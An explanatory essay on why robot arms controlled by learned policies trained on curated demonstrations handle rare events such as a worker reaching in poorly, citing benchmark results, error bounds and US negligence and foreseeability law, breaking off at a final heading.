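# Why industrial robots trained on curated data can fail on rare events, and what that means for safety duties

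## Learned robots and the duties around them

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a factory or warehouse. For decades, technicians have fixed these robots' movements in advance. Some newer robots instead follow a policy, which is a program that turns what the robot senses into movements. The policy is trained on recorded examples and is usually a neural network. Companies choose and clean the examples beforehand and mostly keep successful runs under normal conditions. Engineers call the result curated data, and it tends to leave out unusual situations, such as a box that bursts, a pallet left at an angle, or a person who suddenly leans into the robot's path.

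When a learned robot injures someone during a rare event, a court or regulator has to decide whether the firms that built, installed and ran it could reasonably have foreseen the accident. Some argue that nobody can predict every situation in which a trained network will fail. Others answer that reaching towards a moving machine has long been a known hazard, whatever software controls it.

### Programmed and learned robots

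OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety regulator, called the usual way of setting up a robot at the time "teach-and-repeat". A trained operator uses a portable controller, the teach pendant, to key in the arm's steps one by one at slow speed, and the robot then replays them. Such an arm may use sensors to correct its path as it welds, but it does not choose what to do next.

Industrial robots rely heavily on controlled surroundings. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a production line "designed to admit no surprises", with human supervisors who step in if one occurs anyway. Designers anticipate the likely variations and build in a response to each. A fence also helps prevent surprises. If opening its gate stops the arm, the robot doesn't need to recognise a person, because nobody should be inside while it moves. This stop is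 a safety function, meaning one whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Some installations have no fence and let people and robots share a space, which OSHA's technical manual covers under collaborative applications.

A learned robot depends less on tidy surroundings. It can pick up a box that lies a few centimetres from its usual place, or one of a new size, without new instructions. It is also somewhat less predictable. Heer (2026), press officer of the International Federation of Robotics, warns in *Manufacturing Today* that robots using machine learning do not always behave the same way twice, so workers may wrongly expect them to be consistent.

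Many learned robots are trained for one task. Others run a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers hope these models will handle tasks they were not trained on. In *Physical AI is changing manufacturing*, a World Economic Forum article, Wolf and Willige (2025) expect manufacturers to keep using programmed robots for high-volume work with little variation, alongside both kinds of learned robot.

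### From demonstrations to a policy

One widely used method is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to imitate a person. Someone first steers the robot remotely through the task, which is called teleoperation, and repeats this many times while a computer records each demonstration. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a demonstration can contain camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint angles) and the commands sent to its motors. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, gives two reasons to use behaviour cloning. It spares engineers from writing the numerical reward for good behaviour that learning by trial and error requires, and it reduces the risk that comes with letting a robot experiment.

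Training then adjusts the network until its output matches the recorded commands as closely as possible. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, a paper on choosing robot data, write the quantity to minimise as an average over n demonstrations of H steps each:

L(θ) = (1 / nH) · Σ ℓ(s, a; π_θ)

The policy is π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers. At each recorded step, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, a is the command the demonstrator gave, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the policy's choice departs from a. The sum covers only the recorded steps, so if no demonstration shows a hand beside the pallet, no term penalises a dangerous movement next to a hand. The policy will still output some movement when a hand appears, and whether that movement is safe depends on how the network happens to generalise from the situations in its training data.

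In operation, the policy repeatedly takes in new images, produces a short series of movements and carries out the first few. This lets the robot recover when a box slips. But *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* cautions that such feedback helps with deviations and does not guarantee that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. Engineers use "distribution shift" for a difference between operating conditions and those in the training data, and "out-of-distribution" for a situation that resembles nothing in that data.

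A learned policy can handle some objects that were not in its training data. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, trained a policy to move packages between conveyor belts with the shipping label turned towards a scanner. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that the policy also handled flat envelopes, which had never appeared in training. This kind of generalisation is the main reason to use learning, but the training data does not show its limits.

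According to the same account, Figure's engineers excluded demonstrations that were slow, missed the package or failed. They kept some in which the human operator recovered from a mishap, provided the surroundings, not the operator, had caused it. They also worked with the operators to make their technique more uniform. The company reports that a model trained on curated demonstrations had 40% better throughput despite having a third less data, and that eight hours of well-curated demonstrations were enough for the task. These are the company's measurements of its own product, and they cover handling speed, not injuries.

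Academic work also suggests that curation can improve performance. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which participants taught an arm to open a microwave. Researchers trained one policy on all of a person's demonstrations and another on the best 60%. Over 20 attempts per policy, the one trained on the smaller set consistently had the higher success rate. Chen, Lessing and colleagues give one reason in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*. Demonstrators use different strategies, some of them unreliable or demonstrated too rarely to learn well, and the policy may use one of these at the wrong moment. People often cannot spot the weak strategies by eye, and sorting recordings by hand is slow and expensive.

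In the setting Agia and colleagues study, every demonstration ends in success, yet some still make the robot's policy worse. They therefore run the policy, record which attempts succeed, estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the outcome, and drop the harmful ones or add the most useful new ones. On a simulated benchmark, they reached state-of-the-art results with less than a third of the data.

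Such a method chooses which recordings to keep based on the test runs. If no person ever appears in those runs, a recording in which the arm halts for a person earns no credit, and the method may discard it as a slow run. Curation can also favour more robust behaviour, and Agia and colleagues report that their method picked out strategies that held up under distribution shift. Still, a company that curates for throughput has no particular reason to keep examples of emergencies unless someone asks for them.

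### How common learned control is

The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), puts the worldwide stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026. The release doesn't include the number of robots under learned control, so their share has to be inferred.

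Much of the AI already used in factories is learned vision. A neural network finds the item in the camera image, and separate software plans the arm's path to it. The International Federation of Robotics, in a position paper on AI in robotics, lists object recognition, barcode reading and sorting among the uses of such vision, but describes reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning) for motion and grasping as "still emerging in industrial settings". The company magazine The Agility Effect gives the example of Amazon's Sparrow arm, which uses computer vision and generative AI to identify and pick up millions of differently shaped objects.

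In fully learned control, one network takes in the images and outputs the movements. This matters for safety because the network also determines the arm's path. When only the vision system is learned and it misjudges a box, the arm may grasp at the wrong spot, but planning software still computes its path within limits someone set.

This second kind still seems rare in production. Bruce's trade article *AI Is Driving Increased Deployment of Industrial Robots* calls vision-language-action models a "tantalizing possibility" for car plants and warehouses. Humanoid robots are a rough proxy, since they are often the test bed for learned control. The federation's first count of them, reported in the Straits Times article *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, put 2025 sales for industrial and professional service use at about 7,000. Many of these robots were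 not doing productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted to generate data for AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with single-digit, or sometimes double-digit, numbers of robots per plant. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) adds that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely.

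Some ordinary arms run learned policies and some humanoids do not, so the proxy is inexact in both directions. Still, fully learned control probably accounts for a small minority of the 5 million. That share may grow fairly soon. The International Federation of Robotics said in February 2026 that it expects wide adoption of AI across robotics applications over the next five to ten years, with logistics and warehousing most often cited as the leading sector.

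### Who builds, installs and runs the robot

Several businesses are usually involved in bringing a robot from design to use beside workers. The manufacturer designs the robot or places it on the market under its own name. The integrator builds it into a working installation, with a gripper, conveyors, guards and sensors. The operator runs the installation and usually employs the people who work near it.

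According to the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, the US regulator, OSHA, expects the designer or manufacturer to limit human interaction with the robot and to eliminate hazards or substitute lesser ones. It expects the integrator to review the safety-related parts of the control system and provide protections such as emergency stops and guardrails, and the employer to inform and train the workers.

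Learned control adds a fourth party, the model supplier, which trains the policy or the large model underneath it. The economist Simone Vannuccini writes in *What are VLAMs doing to Robotics?*, a guest post for the International Federation of Robotics, that much of the momentum in vision-language-action models comes from software firms, some of which develop models or control layers for robots but make no hardware. OSHA's three-way division has no obvious place for such a firm.

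One business can also hold several of these roles. Figure, for example, builds its robots and trains their model. An operator that records its own demonstrations to adapt a model it bought takes over part of the developer's work, perhaps without noticing. The microwave experiment was based on the expectation that people without expertise will teach robots new tasks on site. In such a workplace, a shift supervisor may decide which examples to throw away.

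### Risk assessment, negligence, product liability and foreseeability

Before a robot goes into service, the engineers responsible for it carry out a risk assessment. They list the ways the robot could hurt someone, estimate how severe and how likely each injury would be, reduce the risks that are too high, and then reassess what remains. The list must cover both correct use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as reaching past a guard to clear a jam. Safety standards set out the procedure and the safeguards in detail.

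To succeed in a negligence claim, an injured person must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and caused the injury by that failure. In judging what is reasonable, courts expect defendants to go to more trouble and expense to prevent harm that is more likely or more serious.

In a product liability claim, the injured person argues that the product was defective, and in many legal systems need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The defect may be in a single faulty unit, in the design that every unit shares, or in missing warnings and instructions. For a learned robot, a claim of defective design can cover the training data and the safeguards around the policy. Some legal systems also allow a development-risk defence, under which the manufacturer is not liable if the defect could not have been discovered with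 the knowledge available at the time.

These duties all involve foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated the harm. It is usually enough that harm of the same general kind was predictable, even if the exact sequence of events was not. The answer therefore depends heavily on how one describes the accident. Almost any engineer would anticipate an accident described as "the arm struck a worker who reached in", but perhaps nobody would anticipate one described as "the network mistook a grey sleeve for the edge of a carton and sped up". Both descriptions can be true of the same accident, and much of the disagreement over learned robots is about which one a court or a safety engineer should use.

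### A palletising arm as an example

The running example is an invented robot, a camera-guided warehouse arm that lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. Its policy was trained on curated demonstrations. It moves one box per cycle and completes 2 cycles a minute for 16 hours a day, or 2 × 60 × 16 = 1,920 cycles a day.

Suppose that once in 10,000 cycles, a box falls and a person reaches in to pick it up while the arm is working. This is a rare event, one so infrequent that the training data and the tests contain few or no examples of it. But at 1,920 cycles a day, the arm completes 10,000 cycles in a little over five days. Over 300 working days it completes 576,000 cycles, and someone reaches in about 58 times.

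These figures are illustrative and don't describe a real machine. Real rates would depend on the layout, how often boxes fall and the habits of the staff. The one in 10,000 figure is the rate at which someone reaches in. The rate of injury would be lower, because on many of those occasions the arm will be at the far end of its travel, the person will pull back in time, or a safety function will stop the arm.

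## Why training on selected data leaves robots unprepared for rare events

At the rate assumed for the palletising arm, someone reaches into its working area about 58 times a year, but its training data may contain no examples of this. This gap becomes dangerous because a network outputs a movement even for an image unlike any in its training data, small errors move the robot into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and many policies carry out several movements before processing a new image.

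### The missing examples

Suppose the company that trains the arm records 5,000 demonstrations, and people reach in during recording as often as they do at work, once in 10,000 cycles. Any one demonstration then has a chance of 1 − 1/10,000 of containing no such event. The chance that all 5,000 lack it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

There is a 61% chance that the 5,000 demonstrations include no reach-in, about a 30% chance that they include exactly one, and about a 9% chance that they include two or more. At half a minute each, the demonstrations take roughly 42 hours of remote steering. For a 95% chance of recording at least one reach-in, the company would need about 30,000 demonstrations, or 250 hours.

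A single example of a rare event would probably not change the policy much either, because training minimises an average over all recorded steps. If a hand is in view for 3 seconds of one run, in a dataset of 5,000 runs of 30 seconds each, it appears in one in 50,000 steps. A policy that handles those steps badly scores almost as well on the average as one that handles them perfectly.

Reach-ins may also be rarer in demonstrations than the natural rate suggests. If a demonstrator works at a test station where nobody walks past, the rate is zero. Curation makes reach-ins even less likely to appear in the data. When someone reaches in, the person steering the arm will usually pause, which makes the run slow, and Figure's engineers excluded slow runs from their package-handling data. A company that removes every such run will have no recordings of reach-ins. Even a filter unrelated to reach-ins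 makes them more likely to be missing, because fewer recordings remain. If the company keeps 60% of its recordings, as the researchers did in the microwave experiment, 3,000 remain, and the chance that none shows a reach-in rises to about 74%.

At work, the arm encounters a reaching hand about every five days, so after two or three weeks it will probably have encountered more of them than its whole training set contains. Researchers disagree about whether more data would solve the problem. Agia (2026) argues in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that deployed robots will eventually encounter situations that lead to errors, however large or varied their training data.

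### Movements in response to unfamiliar images

A policy trained by behaviour cloning outputs some movement for any image, so a missing example matters more than it would if the policy stopped whenever it received an unfamiliar image. This is a bit like fitting a curve to measurements between 0 and 10 and then reading off its value at 50, where nothing about the value marks it as a guess.

Some policies output a range of possible movements with a probability for each. Training shapes the width of that range only for images similar to the training data, so the width is not a reliable measure of doubt when an image is unfamiliar. The policy may put nearly all the probability on one movement, and that movement may be wrong. Engineers can add a run-time monitor to raise an alarm in such cases, but the policy itself will keep producing commands.

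A robot can do well on tasks close to its training data and still fail when the scene changes. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks in which a robot arm does things like putting a bowl on a plate. Its standard test repeats the training tasks with small changes in where the objects start, and many vision-language-action models complete more than 90% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they took the bottle away, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

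Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran a similar check with an empty instruction, and one model's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they blacked out every camera image, success fell to almost zero, so the models do depend on their cameras. The models seem to depend more on the familiar overall scene than on the object the task concerns.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark, found much the same behaviour but cautioned that this alone does not show that the models memorised their training data. That seems right, since a policy could ignore an instruction simply because the scene always gave the task away. Whatever the explanation, these arms made familiar movements in scenes where those movements no longer made sense. A palletising arm that did the same could keep moving towards the pallet with someone's hand in front of it.

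An unfamiliar image can also make a policy erratic. If some demonstrators passed a post on the left and others on the right, a policy can learn both routes. Agia describes policies whose predictions switch between such conflicting choices from one moment to the next, which can drive the robot into its surroundings. Other policies output nearly the same command repeatedly, and the robot stalls or drifts. A stalled arm is probably less dangerous than a swerving one, but behaviour cloning does not determine which failure a given policy will have.

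### How small errors build up

The training data contains only states that a demonstrator reached, but when the robot is working, the policy's own movements determine which state comes next. Suppose the arm grips a box 1 cm too far to the left. The next image differs slightly from the recorded ones, so the next movement is probably a little worse and may take the arm further off course. Engineers call this compounding error, and Agia gives it as one reason learned policies fail outside the conditions in their training data.

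Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in a 2010 paper, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Their bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + ε · T²

π* is the demonstrator, π is the policy and T is the number of steps in the task. J is the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible). ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

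Over T steps, the policy makes about εT mistakes. In the worst case, a mistake puts the robot somewhere unfamiliar and it never recovers, so each mistake can spoil up to T steps, for a total of about εT². If the robot could always get straight back to the demonstrator's path, each mistake would spoil only a step or so, and the total would grow in proportion to T.

At 10 commands a second, the palletising arm's 30-second cycle has 300 steps. If the policy makes a mistake at one step in 10,000, the bound on the extra error is 0.0001 × 300² = 9, equivalent to 9 completely spoiled steps. If the arm handled two boxes in one continuous task, the number of steps would double to 600 and the bound would quadruple to 36, because it grows with the square of the task's length.

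The bound describes a worst case, and real robots do better because the policy can correct itself with each new image. It also assumes that working conditions match those of the demonstrations, so it does not cover a hand appearing. Still, it helps explain why robots have trouble recovering from rare events. A rare event is likely to push the robot off course, and smooth, curated runs contain few examples of how to get back.

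Fei and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the starting angles of the robot arm's joints while keeping the tasks and objects the same. Success on these familiar tasks fell from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, and from 97.1% to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, another such model.

An arm that moves aside for a person may end up in an unfamiliar position. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) describes a test in which an add-on altered the commands of a policy called π0.5 to keep the arm clear of a moving obstacle. The add-on prevented the collision, but the altered movement left the robot in a state outside its training distribution, and the robot ran out of time before finishing the task.

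Dropped objects cause similar trouble. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* simulated drops by moving the object out of the gripper in the middle of a run and placing it somewhere the arm could still reach. The five policies studied in detail completed 91% to 98% of attempts without disturbances, but between 18% and 65% after a simulated drop. This matters for the palletising arm because the person reaches in when a box falls. If the arm could reliably pick up its own dropped boxes, fewer people would reach for them.

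### Late reactions

An action chunk is a short series of movements that a policy predicts at once. If the palletising arm carries out 8 steps of a chunk before it takes in new images, at 10 steps a second, it can act on an old image for up to 0.8 seconds. At a speed of 1 m/s, it travels 0.8 m in that time. If a hand appears at a random moment, the next image comes 0.4 seconds later on average, but a safety engineer has to plan for the longest delay, which is 0.8 seconds plus the time the network needs to compute a response.

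The five policies studied closely in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* predict chunks of 8, 8, 10, 16 and 32 steps. At 10 steps a second, a policy that carried out all 32 steps would act on one image for 3.2 seconds.

Taking in new images more often did not consistently help when the same researchers tested it. They kept the length of each prediction fixed and varied how much of it the arm carried out before the next image, under five disturbances that occur in the middle of a run, including an obstacle placed on the arm's route. Average success was 21.6% when the arm carried out the whole prediction, 24.1% when it carried out half, and 19.2% when it carried out an eighth. Two policies, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, did better when the arm carried out less of each prediction before the next image, while Anchor-Align did better when it carried out more.

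So delay does not seem to be the main reason for failure in those tests. A policy that lacks a good response to an obstacle will not produce one just because the image arrives sooner. Very frequent updates may also do harm, because each new prediction can contradict the last, for example by switching between the left and right routes round a post.

Chunk length can still matter. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a fixed commitment with one that its method shortened as needed. The two performed about equally with chunks of 10 steps, but with chunks of 15 and 20, the adjustable version did better on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, by up to 7.6%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested a different kind of lag, in which the robot receives its commands late. On average, the seven models kept only 48% of their usual success rate.

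These experiments probably understate how much delay matters for injury. A delay of 0.8 seconds may make no difference when an arm is placing a bowl on a plate. But if a hand appears at the start of that delay, an arm moving at 1 m/s will travel 0.8 m before even a policy that responds perfectly to hands can react.

### Tests that disturb the scene

Most of the evidence on how well vision-language-action models perform under unusual conditions comes from altered versions of LIBERO. Researchers take models that do well on the standard tasks, change something about the scene, the robot or the instruction, and count how many attempts still succeed.

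Fei and colleagues tested ten models while varying the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the images. Changes in the starting position and the camera viewpoint reduced performance most. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 92.4% of the time with new backgrounds and 85.8% with new lighting, but only 59.7% with a moved camera. UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% on the standard test to 4.3% when the camera moved. Models with a second camera on the arm's wrist generally held up better.

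These results are from 2025, and newer methods score much higher, but moved cameras and changed starting positions are still the hardest disturbances. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that scores 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a changed starting position, against 98.3% with new lighting. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) made a model much less sensitive to visual changes, but its weaknesses with reworded instructions and new starting positions remained.

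Zhou and colleagues tested three models with 50 attempts per task and found that moving the target object hurt performance especially badly. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator. π0.5, a larger model with more varied training data, could still succeed with shifts of up to roughly 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two in none. The three models perform much more similarly on the standard test.

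In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen and colleagues tested seven models under 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, in 93,800 runs that included undisturbed ones for comparison. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% when averaged over all the disturbances. Covering part of the camera's view did the most harm, with models keeping on average only 33% of their undisturbed success rate. The second most harmful disturbance was error in the robot's reading of its own gripper position, at 39%, and the mildest was adding irrelevant objects to the scene, at 78%.

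The averages hide large differences between models. Motion blur left one model with 2% of its usual success rate and another with 69%. A distracting phrase in the instruction left two models with almost none of their usual success rate, while several others kept more than 60%. A company therefore cannot learn much about its own robot's weak points from tests of another company's robot.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) reports similar tests on real robots. About 30% of the way through a task, the researchers blurred the images, added artificial fog, covered a camera with mesh or switched off the room lights. When the lights went out while the robot was stacking blocks, none of the methods tested made meaningful progress, including the one designed to cope with such disruptions.

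Disturbances can also be much worse in combination. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of disturbances reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than their separate effects would predict. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, some changes that left success at 70% to 99% on their own reduced it to between 9% and 13% when combined. At the pallet, the robot would face a box on the floor, an arm across the camera's view, a shadow and perhaps an awkward starting position for its next movement, all at once.

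### Obstacles that appear during the run

LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-MOR do not include sudden obstacles, and the objects they add are distractions that the arm can mostly ignore. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* comes closer to the case of the reaching hand, with 22 disturbances set up before the run and another 20 that occur during it. In tests of 17 policies on eight tasks, the disturbances during the run lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

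One of the 20 disturbances is an obstacle that appears in the arm's path while it carries an object. The researchers made sure that another, collision-free path remained. With the obstacle, the five policies they examined most closely succeeded about 16% of the time on average, less than with any other disturbance. The average was about 18% when the place where the object should go was blocked. Briefly hiding the target did little harm, which suggests that a policy can get through a short interruption if the scene then returns to normal.

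The team also ran two variations of the obstacle test. In one, they froze the camera images just before the obstacle appeared, so the policy received an outdated view for about an eighth of a normal run. In the other, they made the robot pause. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | No obstacle | Obstacle appears | Obstacle appears, images frozen | Obstacle appears, robot pauses |
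|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 16.8 | 13.8 | 49.4 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 21.1 | 41.3 | 91.3 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 13.9 | 25.6 | 88.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 18.3 | 36.3 | 92.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 9.0 | 50.0 | 98.1 |

Four of the five policies did better with outdated images than with current ones. The most likely explanation is that seeing the unfamiliar obstacle disrupted their movements more than ignoring it would have. A run counted as a success whenever the object reached its destination, so some successful runs may have included contact with the obstacle.

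Pausing restored most of the lost performance for the same four policies, but the researchers imposed the pause because the policies did not reliably pause on their own. OpenVLA-OFT reached only about 49% with a pause and scored close to that under almost every disturbance, so the pause itself seems to have disrupted it. This may be because its training data contains few pauses, which would fit with how companies select demonstrations.

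The policy LingBot-VA was the one clear exception, succeeding in 77% to 100% of attempts with the sudden obstacle, depending on the group of tasks. It belongs to a family of models that learn to predict how a scene will develop as well as what to do, but this cannot fully explain its success, because Cosmos Policy and FastWAM belong to the same family and scored 9% and 18%. After a simulated drop, LingBot-VA succeeded only about 1% of the time, which was among the worst results of the 17 policies.

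The researchers then trained π0.5 further on demonstrations that included obstacles and four other kinds of disturbance. On tasks left out of this extra training, its success rate with obstacles on the route rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. This is good evidence that missing examples were the main cause of the failures, although a company can only add examples of events it has thought of.

Moving obstacles are a harder test than ones that appear and stay put. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy succeeded in 55.6% of runs on one task with a moving obstacle and 5.6% on another. After extra training with stationary obstacles, its success rate rose to 72.2% on the first task and stayed the same on the second. Each task had only 18 runs, so the improvement could easily be due to chance, and the researchers do not claim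 that the skill carried over to moving obstacles.

In *VLA-Stem* (2026), researchers recorded 50 demonstrations on a real robot arm for each of two tasks, stowing and stacking objects, and then added stationary and moving obstacles. The arm collided in 73% to 100% of runs and completed the task in 0% to 20%. A small additional policy, trained in simulation to avoid obstacles, reduced collisions to 20–40% and raised success to 47–60%. These percentages are rough because there were only 15 runs per task and scenario. The system also had an easier job than it would in a warehouse, because it located the obstacles using an extra camera and printed markers, which a worker's hand would not have.

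### Task failure and injury

Nearly all of these tests measure whether the robot finished its task, not whether it would have hurt someone. If an arm stops beside a hand and waits until the time limit, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* counts the run as a failure, though nobody would have been harmed. A test of task success would pass an arm that knocks a hand aside and then puts the box in the right place.

A high success rate can hide collisions. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test with an obstacle in the middle of the table, in which touching the obstacle neither ends the run nor makes it a failure. For robots that move around buildings, *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) calls a run a "dirty success" if the robot reaches its goal but collides with something along the way. A drop in success can also exaggerate the increase in collisions. In *Knocked Off Course* (2026),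 navigating robots were pushed off their routes. Success fell steadily as the pushes grew stronger, but collisions with the target changed much less, and most of the additional failures were not crashes.

Some newer tests count collisions separately. *RoboPRO* (2026) reports each policy's success rate, collision rate and rate of success without collision. It counts a collision when any object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). *ROBOGATE* (2026) lists collisions and missed grasps as separate causes of failure. These measures are closer to what a safety engineer needs, but they still concern objects. A collision count that includes nudging a carton by 2 cm gives little information about the force of a blow to a wrist.

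To get from such tests to an injury rate for the palletising arm, one would have to multiply several quantities:

injuries per year = reach-ins per year × P(hand is in the arm's path) × P(policy does not avoid it) × P(no safety function stops the arm) × P(contact causes injury)

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The benchmarks provide evidence only about the third, and most of that evidence is indirect because they measure whether a robot completes a task, not whether it avoids an obstacle. *VLA-Stem* measures avoidance directly, but only for two tasks, with one arm and one policy per task.

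Suppose that the hand is in the arm's path in one reach-in out of ten, and that the policy fails to avoid it 80% of the time, which is near the low end of the collision rates on the real arm. With 58 reach-ins a year, there would be 58 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 4.6, contacts a year if nothing else intervened. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and a policy with better training data might avoid far more contacts. But even if the policy avoided the hand nine times out of ten, there would be a contact about every 20 months. Whether anyone got hurt would depend on the arm's speed and load, and on whether a safety function stopped the arm first.

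## The case that such accidents are foreseeable

A manufacturer can predict that someone will reach in front of the palletising arm, even though nobody can predict on which day, what the person will be wearing, or how the network will respond to the image. At the assumed rate, the chance that the arm gets through a year without a reach-in is about 1 in 10^25. Even if reach-ins were a hundred times rarer than assumed, a single arm would have a 44% chance of at least one in a year, and a manufacturer with 100 such arms at work should expect about 58 a year among them.

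The manufacturer also has good reason to expect that the policy will sometimes respond badly when a person reaches in. Its staff chose the training data, so they know, or can easily check, that it contains no reaching hands. Most policies also did poorly in tests with a sudden obstacle. The manufacturer can slow the arm, add recordings of people reaching in to the training data, or fit a sensor that stops the arm when anyone comes close. None of these precautions requires knowing the details of the accident in advance.

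The argument is weaker if the manufacturer has tested the arm many times with something like a hand in its path and seen no failures. The manufacturer would still foresee that someone might reach in, but would have some reason to think the policy would respond safely.

### Three stages of a US negligence claim

An injured person suing for negligence in the US has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and two kinds of causation. Factual causation usually means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. Proximate causation means that the breach and the injury are closely enough connected for liability to be fair. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains how courts use foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause.

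A judge decides whether there was a duty, and if the judge finds none, the claim fails before a jury hears it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York court held that a carmaker could owe a duty to people other than its immediate buyer if it could foresee their injury. The same reasoning helps a warehouse worker who did not buy the robot. States now differ widely in how they treat foreseeability. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from the duty stage, Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against it, and New York looks closely at the facts of each case. Abungu cites a survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, which found that most courts consider the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, while only a handful consistently consider the general range of harm the conduct could cause.

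The jury usually decides whether the defendant breached a duty. The exact injury does not have to be foreseeable. In an example from Cardi that Abungu repeats, two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula for breach in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

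B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies this test to the use of AI. For the palletising arm, take the earlier estimate of 4.6 contacts a year if nothing else intervenes, and suppose that one contact in 20 causes an injury costing $100,000. The expected loss is 4.6 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $23,000 a year. A sensor that prevented nine in ten of these injuries would save about $20,700 a year, so leaving it out would look careless if it cost $5,000 a year. The calculation doesn't depend on why the network failed.

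At the proximate cause stage, the jury considers whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", in the words of a Connecticut court that Abungu quotes. A claim can fail here if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too strange, or the victim was too far from the danger. But courts have sometimes accepted strange chains of events. In one case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

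### Four descriptions of one accident

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the grey sleeve, the worker was reaching in for a fallen box and the arm broke their wrist. The table gives four accurate descriptions of this accident, from narrowest to broadest.

| Description | Could the manufacturer have anticipated it? | A robot injury it would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| The network mistook a grey sleeve for a carton's edge and sped up | Almost certainly not | The same accident with a blue sleeve that the network mistook for a shadow |
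| The policy made a dangerous movement when a person appeared in its images | Probably, if the training data contained no people | A brake fails and the arm drops onto someone |
| The moving arm struck a worker who reached in for a fallen box | Yes, because people reach in about 58 times a year | The arm's wiring catches fire |
| The robot injured someone | Yes | None |

A manufacturer in a state that decides duty on detailed facts could use the narrowest description to argue that no reasonable company would have anticipated this particular error, and might win before trial. A judge who used either of the two broadest descriptions would let the case continue.

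Abungu shows the same effect with a hypothetical case in which a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient dies. If the family must show that this scheduling error was predictable, the developer can blame an unexpected interaction between its software and the hospital's data. If the family only has to show that a malfunction caused the death, they easily establish a duty.

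A sensible way to choose between the descriptions is to consider what the manufacturer allegedly did wrong. If the complaint is that it fitted no sensor to stop the arm, the third description fits, because this was careless due to the danger of the arm striking someone who reached in. The colour of the sleeve doesn't matter, because the sensor would have worked for any colour. A narrower description is fairer if the arm already had every reasonable safeguard and only a recording of a grey sleeve would have prevented the accident. The claimant then needs to explain why the manufacturer should have thought of grey sleeves.

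### Unpredictability as a design choice

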